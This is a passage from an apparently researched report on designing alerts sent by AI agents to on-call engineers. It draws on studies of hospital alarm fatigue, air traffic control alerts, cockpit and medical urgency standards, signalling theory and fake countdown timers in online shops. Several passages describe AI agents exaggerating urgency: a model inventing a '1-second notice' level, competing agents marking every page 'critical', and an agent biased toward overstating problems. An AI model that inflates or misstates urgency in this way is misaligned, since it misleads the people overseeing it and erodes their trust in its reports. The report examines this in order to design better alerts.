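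The same reasoning shows that *f* varies. Under probability matching, an engineer who has received nine true pages and one false one answers 90% of pages, and a second false page lowers this to 82%. After nine true pages and 100 false ones, another false page makes almost no difference, because the engineer already ignores most pages. Manzey's first experiment suggests instead that people answer nearly everything until the share of true alarms falls somewhere between 70% and 50%. The second false page would then do almost no harm, and most of the harm would come from the false pages that lower the agent's share of true pages through that range. According to Manzey and colleagues, an earlier experiment by Getty and others found a similar drop at a lower share of true alarms: people responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true, and slowly when 25% were.

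### Alarms in hospitals

Hospital alarms are often less reliable than most alarms in laboratory experiments. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports a total of 2,558,760 monitor alarms over 31 days in the 77 adult intensive-care beds of a San Francisco medical centre. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes at each bed.

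Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for six abnormal heart rhythms against all seven available heart signals and other evidence, such as blood pressure and oxygen readings. They judged 88.8% of these alarms false, a rate that applies only to those six types and not to all 2.5 million alarms. Even a patient brushing their teeth can set off an alarm for a stopped heart. Many of the true alarms were also a nuisance. Of 168 correct alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

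Unlike Drew and colleagues, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) measured how staff responded to alarms, in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*. They placed up to six cameras in each patient's room at a children's hospital and filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours. They timed how long each nurse took to enter the room or look in after a potentially critical alarm, then compared this with the number of non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours. Non-actionable alarms include both false alarms and nuisance alarms. Only 13% of alarms about patients' condition in intensive care, and 1% on the general ward, needed action.

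Nurses responded more slowly after more non-actionable alarms. In intensive care, the estimated response time rose from 2.8 minutes after fewer than 30 such alarms to 5.3 minutes after 30 to 79, and to 8.5 minutes after 80 or more. On the ward, it rose from 7.7 to 11.5 to 15.6 minutes across the same groups. These estimates come from a statistical model, and the raw times on the ward don't rise as consistently. The median was lowest after 80 or more alarms, at 8.3 minutes, compared with 9.8 after fewer than 30. The increase was among the slower responses. Nurses responded to three-quarters of alarms within 18 minutes after fewer than 30 non-actionable alarms, but took 58 minutes to do so after 80 or more.

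Bonafide and colleagues describe the result as consistent with alarm fatigue, not as proof of it. Their sample was too small to adjust for the nurses' workload or the patients' age and severity of illness. For example, a restless baby might shake a sensor loose 80 times in two hours while the nurse is busy with a sicker child next door. The nurse's slow response would then be weak evidence of lost trust in alarms.

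A larger study by the same team found even fewer alarms that needed action. Becker's Hospital Review's *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms* reports that the researchers filmed 38 nurses caring for 100 children over 551 hours. Of 11,745 alarms, 50 needed action, or about one in 235, and the adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) lists influences on response time, including how long a nurse had been working, how severe the patient's condition was and how many patients each nurse had.

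The response times are less worrying given that nurses consider much more than the sound of a monitor. For *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017) filmed the rooms of ten infants in a Dutch newborn unit for about 2,400 hours. When no nurse was in the room, one arrived within 90 seconds after only 26% of critical alarms. But in a questionnaire, most of the unit's nurses called critical alarms clinically relevant, and only 23% said that they went to the room immediately. Nurses first checked their handheld devices and considered what they knew about the infant.

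The pattern of responses fits that account. Nurses were more likely to respond to a slow heartbeat than to low oxygen, and more likely to respond the longer an alarm lasted. They responded faster to unstable infants than to those with chronic illnesses. These nurses chose which alarms to answer, whereas someone following probability matching would answer a random 26%.

Waiting briefly before responding is also a way of checking, because many alarms stop by themselves. In a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026). But waiting is also risky. Joshi and colleagues cite research that links episodes of low oxygen longer than a minute to death and disability in very premature infants. A nurse who waits 30 seconds avoids most unnecessary trips, but has only 30 seconds of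 that minute left if the alarm is serious.

Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, found that staff responded quickly, and only slightly more slowly when there were more alarms. Three Swedish emergency departments had 396,011 alarms in two months, 85% of them for technical problems such as a loose electrode. Staff confirmed high-severity alarms after a median of 11 seconds and low-severity ones after 132 seconds. An extra 128 alarms per hour was associated with a delay of one more second for high-severity alarms and about 27 more seconds for low-severity ones.

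These figures are hard to compare with those from the Philadelphia video study by Bonafide and colleagues, because they are based on staff pressing a button on the monitor to confirm an alarm. Staff had to do this at the bedside for high-severity alarms, so a fast response may partly reflect a wish to stop the noise. Johansson and colleagues could not tell which alarms were false or whether the patient received any treatment. In interviews, some staff thought frequent alarms delayed responses, while others thought colleagues still reacted quickly to the most severe ones. The data are compatible with the second view and give little support to the idea that alarm fatigue slows all responses equally.

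### Reported fatigue and counts of deaths

Many studies of alarm fatigue rely on nurses' reports of how they feel instead of measuring what they do. In *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, Hohenwallner, Ufelmann and colleagues (2025) surveyed 70 nurses at a Munich hospital. The average score was 17.7 out of 36, which they call moderate to high fatigue. The questionnaire includes questions about whether alarms reduce concentration or cause headaches and whether the ward regularly updates its alarm procedures, so a nurse could score highly and still answer every alarm immediately.

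Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, reviewed 13 studies, most of them based on nurses' own reports, and did not exclude any for weak methods. The nurses described exhaustion, anxiety and indifference to repeated alarms. In one reviewed study, 93% of respondents said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. Such answers cannot show how long responses take or how many alarms go unanswered, but they are better evidence of distress. That distress counts toward *c*, the harm of interrupting someone, even if the person's responses never slow down.

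Alarm fatigue has probably contributed to deaths. Drew and colleagues describe a much-publicised case in which a patient's heart stopped after several low heart-rate alarms that nobody on the unit remembered hearing. Federal officials concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed. But counts of "alarm-related" deaths include many other failures. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, lists 98 alarm-related events over three and a half years in its *Sentinel Event Alert, Issue 50* (2013). Of these events, which include falls and medication errors, 80 were fatal. The Joint Commission warns against using the figures to estimate how common such events are, because reporting is voluntary and covers only a small proportion of them.

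Other totals depend heavily on what officials count. The Joint Commission also cites a US Food and Drug Administration database that lists 566 alarm-related deaths between January 2005 and June 2010. For the same period, the Massachusetts Nurses Association puts the number of manufacturers' reports of monitor-related deaths at 216.

In a Pennsylvania review, closer reading greatly reduced the number of deaths linked to alarms. *Physiologic Alarm Management* (Lacker, 2011) describes a search of the state's incident reports that combined words such as "alarm" and "monitor" with a record of death, and found 187 reports from six and a half years. Analysts at the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority linked 35 of these deaths to some aspect of alarm management, and the Massachusetts Nurses Association says that nine of the 35 involved alarm fatigue. Even the count of nine depends on judgement.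 For example, nurses often turned the volume down to spare patients and staff the noise, and one reviewer may call the result alarm fatigue while another calls it a wrong setting.

### Alerts in air traffic control

Air traffic controllers also receive many unnecessary alerts, but the best evidence on their behaviour shows no cry-wolf effect. A conflict alert warns a controller that two aircraft are about to come closer than the rules allow. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar records around 497 such alerts at five facilities and found that 47% were false. The journal version reports 495 alerts, of which 45% were false.

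The researchers looked for a change in either aircraft's path, which would show that the controller had acted, and measured how soon it came. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not ignore more true alerts or respond later, which suggests that false alerts had not taught them to distrust the system. They also did not let more aircraft come too close together. Controllers had often acted before the alert appeared. Wickens and colleagues compared only five facilities, so they could have missed a small effect, but a large one should have been visible.

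Federal Aviation Administration researchers estimated higher rates of unnecessary alerts in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2008). In centres that handle aircraft between airports, an estimated 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of warnings that an aircraft was too low were unnecessary. In facilities that handle traffic near airports, the estimates were 44% and 61%. The researchers based these figures on how long alerts lasted and on how often and when controllers responded.

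That method makes the estimates a poor test of the cry-wolf effect, because when a controller wrongly ignores an alert, the lack of a response can make the alert look unnecessary. The estimates also differ from the 47% in counting unnecessary alerts rather than false ones. The share of unnecessary alerts can be higher, because an alert about a real conflict is true but unnecessary if the controller has already begun to resolve it.

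In *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, Diack, Blundell and Li (2024) had three experienced controllers review all 315 conflict alerts that one system produced in West African airspace over 11 months. Only two were true, so 99.4% were false. In most cases, the system had combined radar and satellite-based positions badly and displayed one aircraft as two that seemed about to collide.

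In a survey of 26 controllers, 73% said they analysed such an alert before acknowledging it, and 27% said they simply suppressed it. Diack and colleagues found no incident involving a false or missed alert. That is weak reassurance, since there were only two true alerts in 11 months and controllers had little opportunity to ignore one. The survey also relies on controllers' own accounts, with no measured response times to check them against.

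### Why the fields differ

Reliability may explain part of the difference between the hospital and radar studies. Slightly more than half of the alerts in the radar study were true, compared with 11% of the heart-rhythm alarms that Drew's team examined. In Getty's experiment, people still responded quickly when 39% of alarms were true. But reliability alone would not explain why most of the West African controllers say they still analyse alerts that are almost never true.

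People's ability to check an alert explains these results better. A controller already has both aircraft on the screen, with their heights and speeds, and can judge within seconds whether they are in conflict. In the Philadelphia study, a nurse outside the room got a text message with only the room number and the word "monitor", and usually had to walk to the room to check the alarm. This difference between controllers and nurses closely matches the one between Manzey's first two experiments. In the Dutch unit, more than half of the nurses said they would like to see the patient's signals on their handheld devices, which would give them some of the information they need to check an alarm remotely, as a controller can.

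Workload affects whether people check alarms when they can. The West African system produced about one conflict alert a day, so a controller has time to examine each one. With 187 audible alarms per bed per day, a nurse with two patients would need more than six hours a day to spend one minute on each alarm. In Manzey's fourth experiment, adding a single task made people ignore most of the least reliable alarms, even though they could check them.

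False alarms may also do less damage when people understand what causes them. Controllers in West Africa know that if they close an aircraft's record just before it leaves their airspace, they can get a conflict alert when it passes near another aircraft. They can discount that alert and still trust one about two aircraft in the middle of their sector. Similarly, a nurse who knows that a chronically ill infant often sets off brief alarms can discount those and still trust other alarms. This explanation has the least evidence, because none of these studies varied how well people understood the false alarms while keeping their number the same. People who understand a false alarm can also dismiss a real problem that resembles it.

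An engineer paged at three in the morning is in some ways closer to the ward nurse than to the controller, because the engineer was not watching the servers and has to get up and open a laptop to find out whether the alert is true. Researchers have not tested whether the results carry over to agents' pages, though a later section covers some evidence on how people approve agents' permission requests. If the results do carry over, the owner should make each page quick to check, for example by including a graph of the disk's free space over the past day.

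An agent's written explanation is a weaker check on its alert than the original data. The temperature image in Manzey's experiments was always correct and did not depend on the alarm system. If an agent misreads a log and then summarises it to justify a page, the summary will probably repeat the mistake, so the engineer needs to see the log itself.

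## How cockpits and hospital devices grade urgency

Even an engineer who can check every alert needs to know how soon to check each one. Makers of aircraft and medical equipment convey this with a few urgency levels, each with its own colour or sound. Regulators and standards bodies have defined what the levels mean, and psychologists have measured how people react to them.

### Three levels for airline pilots

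In a US airliner, an alert's level depends on how soon the pilots must know about a problem and how soon they must respond. The FAA's rule on cockpit alerts, *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131*, took effect in January 2011 and defines three levels.

| Level | Pilots must know | Pilots must respond | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediately | Immediately | Red |
| Caution | Immediately | Later | Amber or yellow |
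| Advisory | Not necessarily at once | Possibly later | Any except red or green |

To apply the rule, an aircraft manufacturer works through the conditions that its sensors can detect. If the pilots don't need to know about a condition, it should not set off an alert. Otherwise the manufacturer assigns one of the three levels and, where necessary, ranks the alerts within the warning and caution levels. Each warning or caution must reach the pilots through at least two senses, for example as a light and a sound. Every alert must help the pilots identify the problem and choose a response, and must disappear when the problem does.

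None of the levels indicates how likely the problem is to be real, so a red light looks the same whether its sensor is nearly always right or often wrong. The rule instead requires manufacturers to design the system to prevent inappropriate or unnecessary alerts. If the alerting system fails and its noise interferes with flying, the pilots must be able to silence it, but not by accident or out of habit. The cockpit must then show clearly that an alert is off.

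### Busy moments and simultaneous alerts

The FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), an advisory circular that describes one accepted way to comply with the rule, ranks time-critical warnings first, followed by other warnings, cautions and then advisories. Time-critical warnings cover dangers such as flying towards the ground. Each has its own voice message or tone and its own display directly in front of each pilot, so pilots don't have to look elsewhere to find out what is wrong.

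Pilots should hear only one alert at a time. A sound that has started should normally finish, but a more urgent alert must interrupt it if waiting would delay the pilots' response too much. The system may repeat the interrupted alert afterwards if the problem is still there.

Manufacturers can also inhibit an alert (withhold it) during a particular phase of flight, such as take-off or landing. The FAA recommends this when the distraction caused by the alert, or the pilots' response to it, could be dangerous. The manufacturer should document analyses and tests showing that the delay does not harm safety. The same fault can also trigger a higher-level alert in some phases of flight, because pilots may have less time to respond near the ground.

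A hypothetical flight shows how these provisions work together. Suppose the manufacturer has classed a failed cooling fan as an advisory and a stopped engine as a caution. The fan fails during the take-off run, but the system withholds the message until the aircraft has climbed to a safe height, then shows it as a line of text without a sound. Hours later, during the descent, the left engine stops. Its generator, generator drive, hydraulic pump and compressed-air supply stop with it, and each could trigger its own message. The system shows a single message about the engine instead, because the engine failure caused the others. An amber light comes on in front of both pilots, a tone sounds, and the message directs them to the right checklist.

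While the engine tone is sounding, the aircraft gets too close to a ridge. A voice calls "pull up", the same words appear in red in front of each pilot, and the tone stops. Once the aircraft has climbed clear, the voice stops. The engine message is still on the screen, with the fan message below it. If the system had presented alerts in the order they occurred, the pilots would have had to get through the fan message and four engine-related messages before learning about the ridge.

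### Sounds that fit the hazard

Pilots have to learn what a colour means, but some sounds seem urgent even to people who have never heard them. Designers can use this to match how urgent a warning seems to how urgent the situation is, which Hellier and Edworthy call urgency mapping in *On using psychophysical techniques to achieve urgency mapping in auditory warnings*.

To find out how much each property of a sound contributes, Hellier and Edworthy (1989), in *Quantifying the Perceived Urgency of Auditory Warnings*, played short bursts of pulses to 12 psychology students. In separate experiments, they varied the number of repetitions, the speed and the length, with seven versions of each and the loudness held constant. The students ranked the sounds by urgency and then rated them from 0 to 100, where 100 was the most urgent sound they could imagine. The ratings closely followed a power law:

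perceived urgency = *k* × (amount of the property)^*m*.

The exponent *m* shows how strongly perceived urgency responds to the property, and *k* is a constant that depends on the units. The last column of the table follows from the exponents.

| Property | Exponent *m* | Increase needed to double perceived urgency |
|---|---|---|
| Number of repetitions | 0.69 | 2.7 times |
| Speed | 0.61 | 3.1 times |
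| Length | 0.49 | 4.1 times |

For repetitions, *k* was 22.13, so going from one repetition to six raises the predicted rating from 22 to 76. Some of the increase may come from length, because more repetitions at the same speed take longer. A fourth experiment varied repetitions and speed together while keeping the length about the same, and the students agreed even more closely on the order. A designer can therefore make a warning seem much more urgent without making it longer or louder, which matters because Hellier and Edworthy thought many existing warnings were already too loud.

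Hellier, Edworthy and Dennis had already shown that a higher pitch also makes a sound seem more urgent. In *Improving auditory warning design*, they worked out how much different properties of a sound must change to raise its urgency by equal steps. They then combined these changes in new sounds and predicted how listeners would rank them by urgency. The predictions closely matched the actual rankings.

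There is some evidence that perceived urgency affects how people act, which ratings of sounds that signal nothing can't show on their own. In Edworthy, Hellier and colleagues' *The Relationship between Task Performance, Reaction Time, and Perceived Urgency*, participants doing a tracking task responded faster to a high-urgency sound than to medium- or low-urgency ones.

Spoken warnings add signal words, such as "danger" or "caution", to indicate the level of a hazard. In *Perceived Urgency in Speech Warnings*, Weedon, Hellier and colleagues had people rate signal words spoken in urgent, non-urgent and monotone styles. The ratings differed significantly between styles, so a word's apparent urgency depends partly on its delivery. The FAA allows some inflection in cockpit voices but advises against a tone of tension or panic, because pilots from different cultures may misinterpret it. The content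 of the message should be enough on its own.

### Priorities for medical alarms

Medical devices follow a similar scheme under the standard IEC 60601-1-8, which defines high, medium and low alarm priorities by degree of urgency (International Electrotechnical Commission [IEC], 2006). An amendment requires that these priorities be set through a formal risk management process (IEC, 2020).

Under the medical standard's explanatory notes on *Subclause 6.1.2*, a problem is "immediate" if it is likely to injure or kill the patient within seconds to several minutes unless someone corrects it. The few problems that qualify include a stopped heart, extremely low blood oxygen and a radiation beam that stays on at high energy. The cockpit rule gives no such times and leaves manufacturers to decide what "immediate" means for each condition.

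Clinicians also have more discretion than pilots. A cockpit warning by definition requires an immediate response, whereas a medical alarm's priority only suggests how fast to respond, and the speed depends on the clinician's assessment. Nurses in the Dutch newborn unit, for example, considered what they knew about an infant before going to the room. Priority levels can still make a large difference. In the Swedish emergency departments, staff confirmed high-severity alarms about 12 times as fast as low-severity ones.

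Until 2020 the standard's alarms were five-note melodies, which *Improved pointer in auditory alarms enhances response accuracy* describes as difficult to learn and recognise. *Re-Sounding Alarms* explains that the amended standard uses separate sounds for an alarm's cause and its urgency. The first sound resembles something in the real world and represents the source of the problem, such as the heart or the power supply. The second has one note for low urgency, three for medium and ten for high. Edworthy, Talbot and Martin (2025), in *Responding to clinical alarms in unfolding simulated clinical scenarios*, found that volunteers responded more accurately to the realistic sounds than to tones like the older ones. This supports the new way of indicating the cause, but it doesn't show whether people respond better to the three urgency levels.

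The standard also sets a minimum for the alarm system as a whole. Under *A.1 General guidance*, clinicians should be more likely to notice a problem and respond correctly with the alarms than without them. If nurses have learned to ignore the alarms, the system could fall short of this minimum even if every alarm has the correct priority.

### Alarms that indicate how certain they are

The cockpit levels and medical priorities don't show how likely an alert is to be true. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed showing this with a likelihood alarm, which has several thresholds instead of one, in *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988). Weak evidence of a problem might produce a yellow light and strong evidence a red one, so people can save their effort for the alerts most likely to be true. In their experiment, which had only four participants, the display improved responses to alerts when a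 simultaneous tracking task was hard, but did not improve the tracking.

*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) tested how many grades are useful. In the experiment, 44 students worked in the simulated chemical plant from Manzey's earlier experiments and had no way to check an alert. Of every 100 containers, 30 were faulty and 68 triggered an alert. One group saw only red alerts, another red and yellow, and a third red, amber and yellow. All three systems were equally good at telling faulty containers from sound ones.

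| Group | Alert | Share true | Alerts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One colour | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Two colours | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Three colours | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

Participants with two colours made fewer wrong decisions than those with one, and those with three colours made fewer still. The improvement came from fewer unnecessary repairs. If participants had chosen at random among alerts of the same colour, they would have repaired about 22 sound containers with one colour, 10 with two and 9 with three. Letting a faulty container through is the more dangerous error in most real plants, but the groups did not differ significantly in how many they let through.

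Wiczorek and colleagues noticed that the third group treated yellow almost like green. Perhaps the extra colour had helped only because it led people to set a stricter threshold of their own. The same team later tested this with 60 students by adding a system with a single red alarm and a stricter threshold, equivalent to combining red and amber. About 69% of its alarms were true, and participants responded to all of them. They let fewer faulty containers through than participants with graded alerts did, even though their system missed more faults.

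A single alarm with a strict threshold may do much worse where real problems are rarer than faulty containers were in the plant. For two-thirds of its alerts to be true, the detector in the previous section had to miss six of ten emergencies. Adding a lower grade of alert lets the system report some of those six without paging anyone, but this helps only if people eventually read them.

Adding alert levels can also worsen performance. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, had two groups of 12 student pilots keep a cursor on target while watching for other aircraft on a collision course. Some sessions had only a conflict alert, and others added an intermediate alert for borderline cases. The extra level brought no overall benefit in either experiment. In the first, it made tracking about 7% less accurate.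 It also slowed responses to conflicts when tracking was difficult but sped them up when tracking was easy.

The results may conflict partly because the middle level meant different things. In the chemical plant, yellow and amber indicated a probability. In the pilots' task, the intermediate alert meant that the other aircraft would pass either three miles away, which counted as a conflict, or four, which did not. The alert identified the hardest cases but did not make them easier, because pilots still had to judge the distance on the screen.

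### Levels and certainty in an agent's messages

These experiments used lights, tones and short spoken phrases, so we are inferring that their results apply to an agent that writes sentences. The most useful practice to copy is using few urgency levels, each defined by when the person must act. For the overnight agent, a page could mean "start within ten minutes", a message "act when you wake up", and an item in the daily summary "act today if at all".

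The agent should choose the level from this fixed list and keep the rest of the message plain. Otherwise, a language model can keep inventing new degrees of alarm, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with its "1-second notice". Cockpit text messages are a good pattern because they name the system, the part affected and what is wrong with it.

The message should state the probability separately, since a deadline doesn't convey it. For the filling disk, the agent might write: "Act before 7 a.m. Order database, main disk, filling up. 30% likely to be full by 7; otherwise these are temporary backup files. If it fills, the shop loses about $1,000 an hour." An engineer who finds only backup files then has less reason to think the agent was wrong. Wiczorek and colleagues similarly argue that people may not count a yellow alert as an error when there turns out to be no problem, because they were told only that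 there might be one.

But people may ignore an alert that is labelled as improbable. The students answered one of 34 yellow alerts, which was sensible because both kinds of error lost them two points and only 18% of those alerts were true. Ignoring improbable alerts would be disastrous for the endangered customer records, where even a 5% chance justifies a page. The agent therefore has to state the possible loss alongside the probability and keep the instruction to act now, or the engineer may see "5% likely" and ignore the page.

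Companies that run several agents also need a single ranking for all their alerts. When a manufacturer adds a separate sound system to an older aircraft, the FAA wants one scheme that ranks the new system's alerts against the existing ones. If three agents each paged the same engineer about their most urgent problem, they would need a similar scheme, because none of them can tell from its own work whether another agent's problem should come first.

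### Hazards that nobody listed

Aircraft manufacturers can make their alert levels consistent because they know in advance which conditions their systems will report. They choose a level for each condition, document the reasons and put the system through certification tests. Pilots train for the same conditions and have checklists for most of them. An AI agent may have to grade an event that nobody anticipated, such as a colleague's account downloading the entire customer list at three in the morning. The download might be theft, or the colleague might be preparing for a meeting in another time zone.

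The agent's owner can still set the levels in advance for familiar hazards, such as a full disk or an expiring certificate. For everything else, the owner can give the agent a general test like the medical standard's, based on how soon serious harm would occur if nobody acted. A device manufacturer applies that test in advance, with time to consult clinicians and records of past injuries. The agent has to apply it on the spot with whatever information it has, so it may pick the wrong level even if the scale is well defined.

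For the same reason, withholding alerts is riskier for an agent. An aircraft manufacturer can inhibit a fan message during take-off because it knows what the message means and has shown that a short delay is safe. An agent that holds back a strange alert while the engineer gives a presentation has no comparable evidence. If it can't tell whether the problem can wait, it would do better to contact someone else on call.

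## Why senders exaggerate: false urgency in online shops

A sender that profits when people respond to its messages has a reason to overstate their urgency, however well it can judge the real stakes. An online shop, for example, gains when a customer hurries to buy before an offer ends, even if the offer won't actually end. An aircraft manufacturer lacks this incentive because it gains nothing when pilots respond to a warning they could have ignored.

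The rule *p* × *D* > *c* assumes that the sender cares about the recipient's gains and losses. Suppose the sender earns a fixed sum whenever the recipient responds and loses nothing when the alert is false. The sender then does best to alert every time, whatever *p* is, at the urgency level that gets the most responses. The only drawback for the sender is that people may trust its later alerts less, which hardly matters to a shop that sells someone a mattress once in ten years.

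Bliss, Dunn and Fuller (1995), in *Reversal of the Cry-Wolf Effect*, found that people answered more alarms when the alarms sounded more urgent. A hospital could use this to draw nurses to the alarms that matter most, but a sender that profits from every response would make all its alerts sound urgent.

Competition for attention can lead even well-meaning senders to exaggerate. Suppose two teams run agents that page the same engineer, and each team's manager watches how fast the engineer responds. If one agent marks all its pages "critical", the engineer answers those first, so the other team has to do the same to keep up. Once both agents mark everything critical, each team waits about as long as before, but the engineer can no longer tell from the label whether a page is about a failing database or a full log folder. Neither team can stop on its own, because the engineer would then answer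 its pages last.

### Costless messages between people who want different things

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel worked out how much a message can convey when the sender and receiver want different things and the sender faces no penalty for exaggerating. Economists call such messages cheap talk.

Their best-known example also applies to alerts. Suppose a problem's true urgency is a number from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and only the agent knows it. The engineer wants to respond with that much effort. The agent wants 10 points more, perhaps because its maker gets blamed for slow responses but doesn't pay for the engineer's time. Each of them loses the square of the difference between the effort they want and the effort the engineer makes. Both know that the agent wants 10 points more than the engineer does.

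The engineer can't rely on exact numbers in this situation. If the engineer believed the agent's numbers, the agent would report a 50 as a 60. If the engineer subtracted 10 to correct for this, the agent would report 70, and so on up to the top of the scale.

The agent can still report honestly with two vague levels. If "low" means anything below 30 and "high" means anything above it, the engineer responds to "low" with 15 and to "high" with 65, the middle of each range. An agent that sees a problem of 25 wants a response of 35, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it honestly says "low". An agent that sees a problem of 50 wants a response of 60, so it honestly says "high". The agent is indifferent only at exactly 30, because the response it wants, 40, is halfway between 15 and 65.

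The more the agent's wishes differ from the engineer's, the fewer levels can carry information:

| Extra response the agent wants | Most levels that work | Range of true urgency at each level |
|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | Exact numbers |
| 2 points | 5 | 0–4, 4–16, 16–36, 36–64, 64–100 |
| 10 points | 2 | 0–30, 30–100 |
| 25 points or more | 1 | 0–100 |

If the difference is 25 points or more, the engineer learns nothing from the alerts and should respond to each one with 50. The top level always covers the widest range of problems. Even an agent that wants only two extra points can't credibly distinguish a problem of 65 from one of 95, and this is the range where the engineer would most like to tell problems apart.

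In this model, the engineer allows for the agent's exaggeration, so their average response is exactly right. The agent therefore gets no extra effort on average, and both sides are worse off because the alerts lose detail. A bias towards understatement would do the same damage. The forecaster in Economou's example had that kind of bias, because they feared embarrassment more than the public feared wasted protection.

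Unlike the sender in this model, a shop wants the sale whether or not the deadline is real, so the theory predicts that a well-informed shopper would learn nothing from a countdown timer and ignore it. Shopping also differs from the model because many shoppers don't know how often timers are false. Some timers are true, and shops can use the trust these create to profit from false ones.

### Catching a false timer

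A shopper can test a countdown by waiting to see whether the offer ends when it does. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019) reports this test for a large number of shops. A dark pattern is a design that steers, pressures or deceives users into choices they might not otherwise make. The researchers wrote a program that visited about 53,000 product pages on some 11,000 English-language shopping sites, tried to add each product to the cart and continued towards the checkout. Software then grouped similar phrases from those pages, and the researchers read through the groups for suspicious ones.

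To test the timers, the program returned to each site every four hours for five days. The researchers joined its screenshots into videos and watched what happened when the countdown reached zero. They called a timer deceptive if it restarted with the same offer, or if the offer remained after it ran out. On one clothing site, a "member exclusive" was still available after its 60 minutes had passed.

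They also checked two other kinds of message. For low-stock messages, such as "only 3 left", they looked for numbers that changed between visits and then traced how the site produced them. For activity messages, such as "35 people added this item to cart", they read the page's code.

| Message | Found | Shown to be deceptive | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown timer | 393 on 361 sites | 157 on 140 sites | 40% |
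| Low-stock message | 632 on 581 sites | 17 on 17 sites | 3% |
| Activity message | 313 on 264 sites | 29 on 20 sites | 9% |

Sixteen of the 17 sites with deceptive low-stock messages lowered the stock number on a fixed schedule, and the other picked it at random whenever the page loaded. Most of the deceptive activity messages also used random numbers.

Low-stock messages are much harder to check than timers, so the 3% does not show that they are more often true. Mathur and colleagues excluded every site whose stock figure stayed the same between visits. This avoided wrongly flagging slow-selling products, but it would also have missed a shop that permanently displayed "only 3 left" while its warehouse was full. They also could not test activity messages that a shop's own server generated. Anyone can check whether an offer ends when its timer runs out, which may be why so many of the proven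 deceptions were timers.

All these counts are minimums for the sites studied, because the program read only text, looked at no more than five products per site and sometimes failed to reach the checkout. It found deceptive timers on only about 1% of all the sites. When the European Commission and national consumer authorities checked 399 online shops for a survey published in January 2023, they found fake countdown timers on 42, or about 11%. The two samples are too different to show a trend.

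Mathur and colleagues identified 22 outside companies that supplied shops with dark patterns as ready-made add-ons, and two of them openly advertised deceptive messages. Eight of the 17 sites with false stock figures used these add-ons. A small shop's owner may have switched one on without asking where its numbers came from, much as a company might install an AI agent without asking what leads it to mark an alert "urgent".

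### Does the pressure sell?

There is good evidence that scarcity messages make people say they are more likely to buy a product. *Scarcity Tactics in Marketing* (Barton, Zlatevska and Oppewal, 2022) pooled more than a hundred studies and found this effect on average. *Scarcity Messages* (Aggarwal, Jun and Huh, 2011) found that limits on quantity had a larger effect than limits on time. These results are weaker evidence about what people spend, because survey respondents don't have to buy anything.

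Experiments on dark patterns suggest that shops have stronger tools than false urgency. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, offered American adults a service of doubtful value. People shown a mild set of dark patterns were more than twice as likely to sign up as those given a plain offer, and people shown an aggressive set were almost four times as likely. In a second experiment, which tested techniques individually, the most effective were hiding information, asking trick questions and making it tedious to refuse, none of which relies on a deadline.

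Shops can test countdown timers on their own customers, so if many shops keep them, that is some evidence that timers are profitable. The evidence isn't strong, because a shop may keep a timer that came free with its software without ever measuring its effect.

### Scarcity that is real

A true deadline is useful information. Suppose a traveller sees a hotel room for $120 and a message that it is the last one at this price. If the message is true, a similar room will cost $160 tomorrow. Booking now means giving up the $15 that comparing other hotels this evening would save on average. If *p* is the probability that the message is true, the stakes are *p* × $40, so the traveller should book now if *p* is more than 37.5%.

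If four in ten such messages are false, *p* is 60% and the traveller should still book. Inventing these messages is profitable because it can be sensible to act on them even when they are often false. A traveller who knows that this site always claims one room is left should ignore the claim and compare prices.

The calculation assumes that the traveller needs a room. Someone who was only browsing may lose nothing by missing the offer and could lose the whole $120 by hurrying. So even a truthful message can mislead people about what is at stake for them.

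Truthful messages can also become a nuisance. One shoe retailer in the crawl showed "only X left" for nearly all of its products. The numbers may have been correct, but they could not have helped a customer decide which shoes to buy first. For sold-out products, the site displayed a "just missed it" message, even if they had been out of stock for days.

Lawmakers have to decide whether to restrict true claims that pressure shoppers as well as false ones. The consultation before the EU's latest proposal included timers and scarcity claims for offers or stock that really were limited, according to *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked*, a commentary by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Banning these outright would deprive someone booking a hotel room of a useful warning. Restricting how they look is easier to defend, because a flashing red clock for a sale that ends in three weeks exaggerates the urgency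 even though the date is right.

### What the law forbids

The CMA (2026), the UK's competition and consumer regulator, reported in May that the mattress company Emma Sleep had admitted to breaking consumer law with misleading countdown timers, false "high demand" messages and false discount claims. A High Court order of 22 May confirmed that the conduct was illegal. The company gave binding undertakings to stop, and it could be in contempt of court if it breaks them. The order left a separate dispute about its "was/now" prices for a trial in June.

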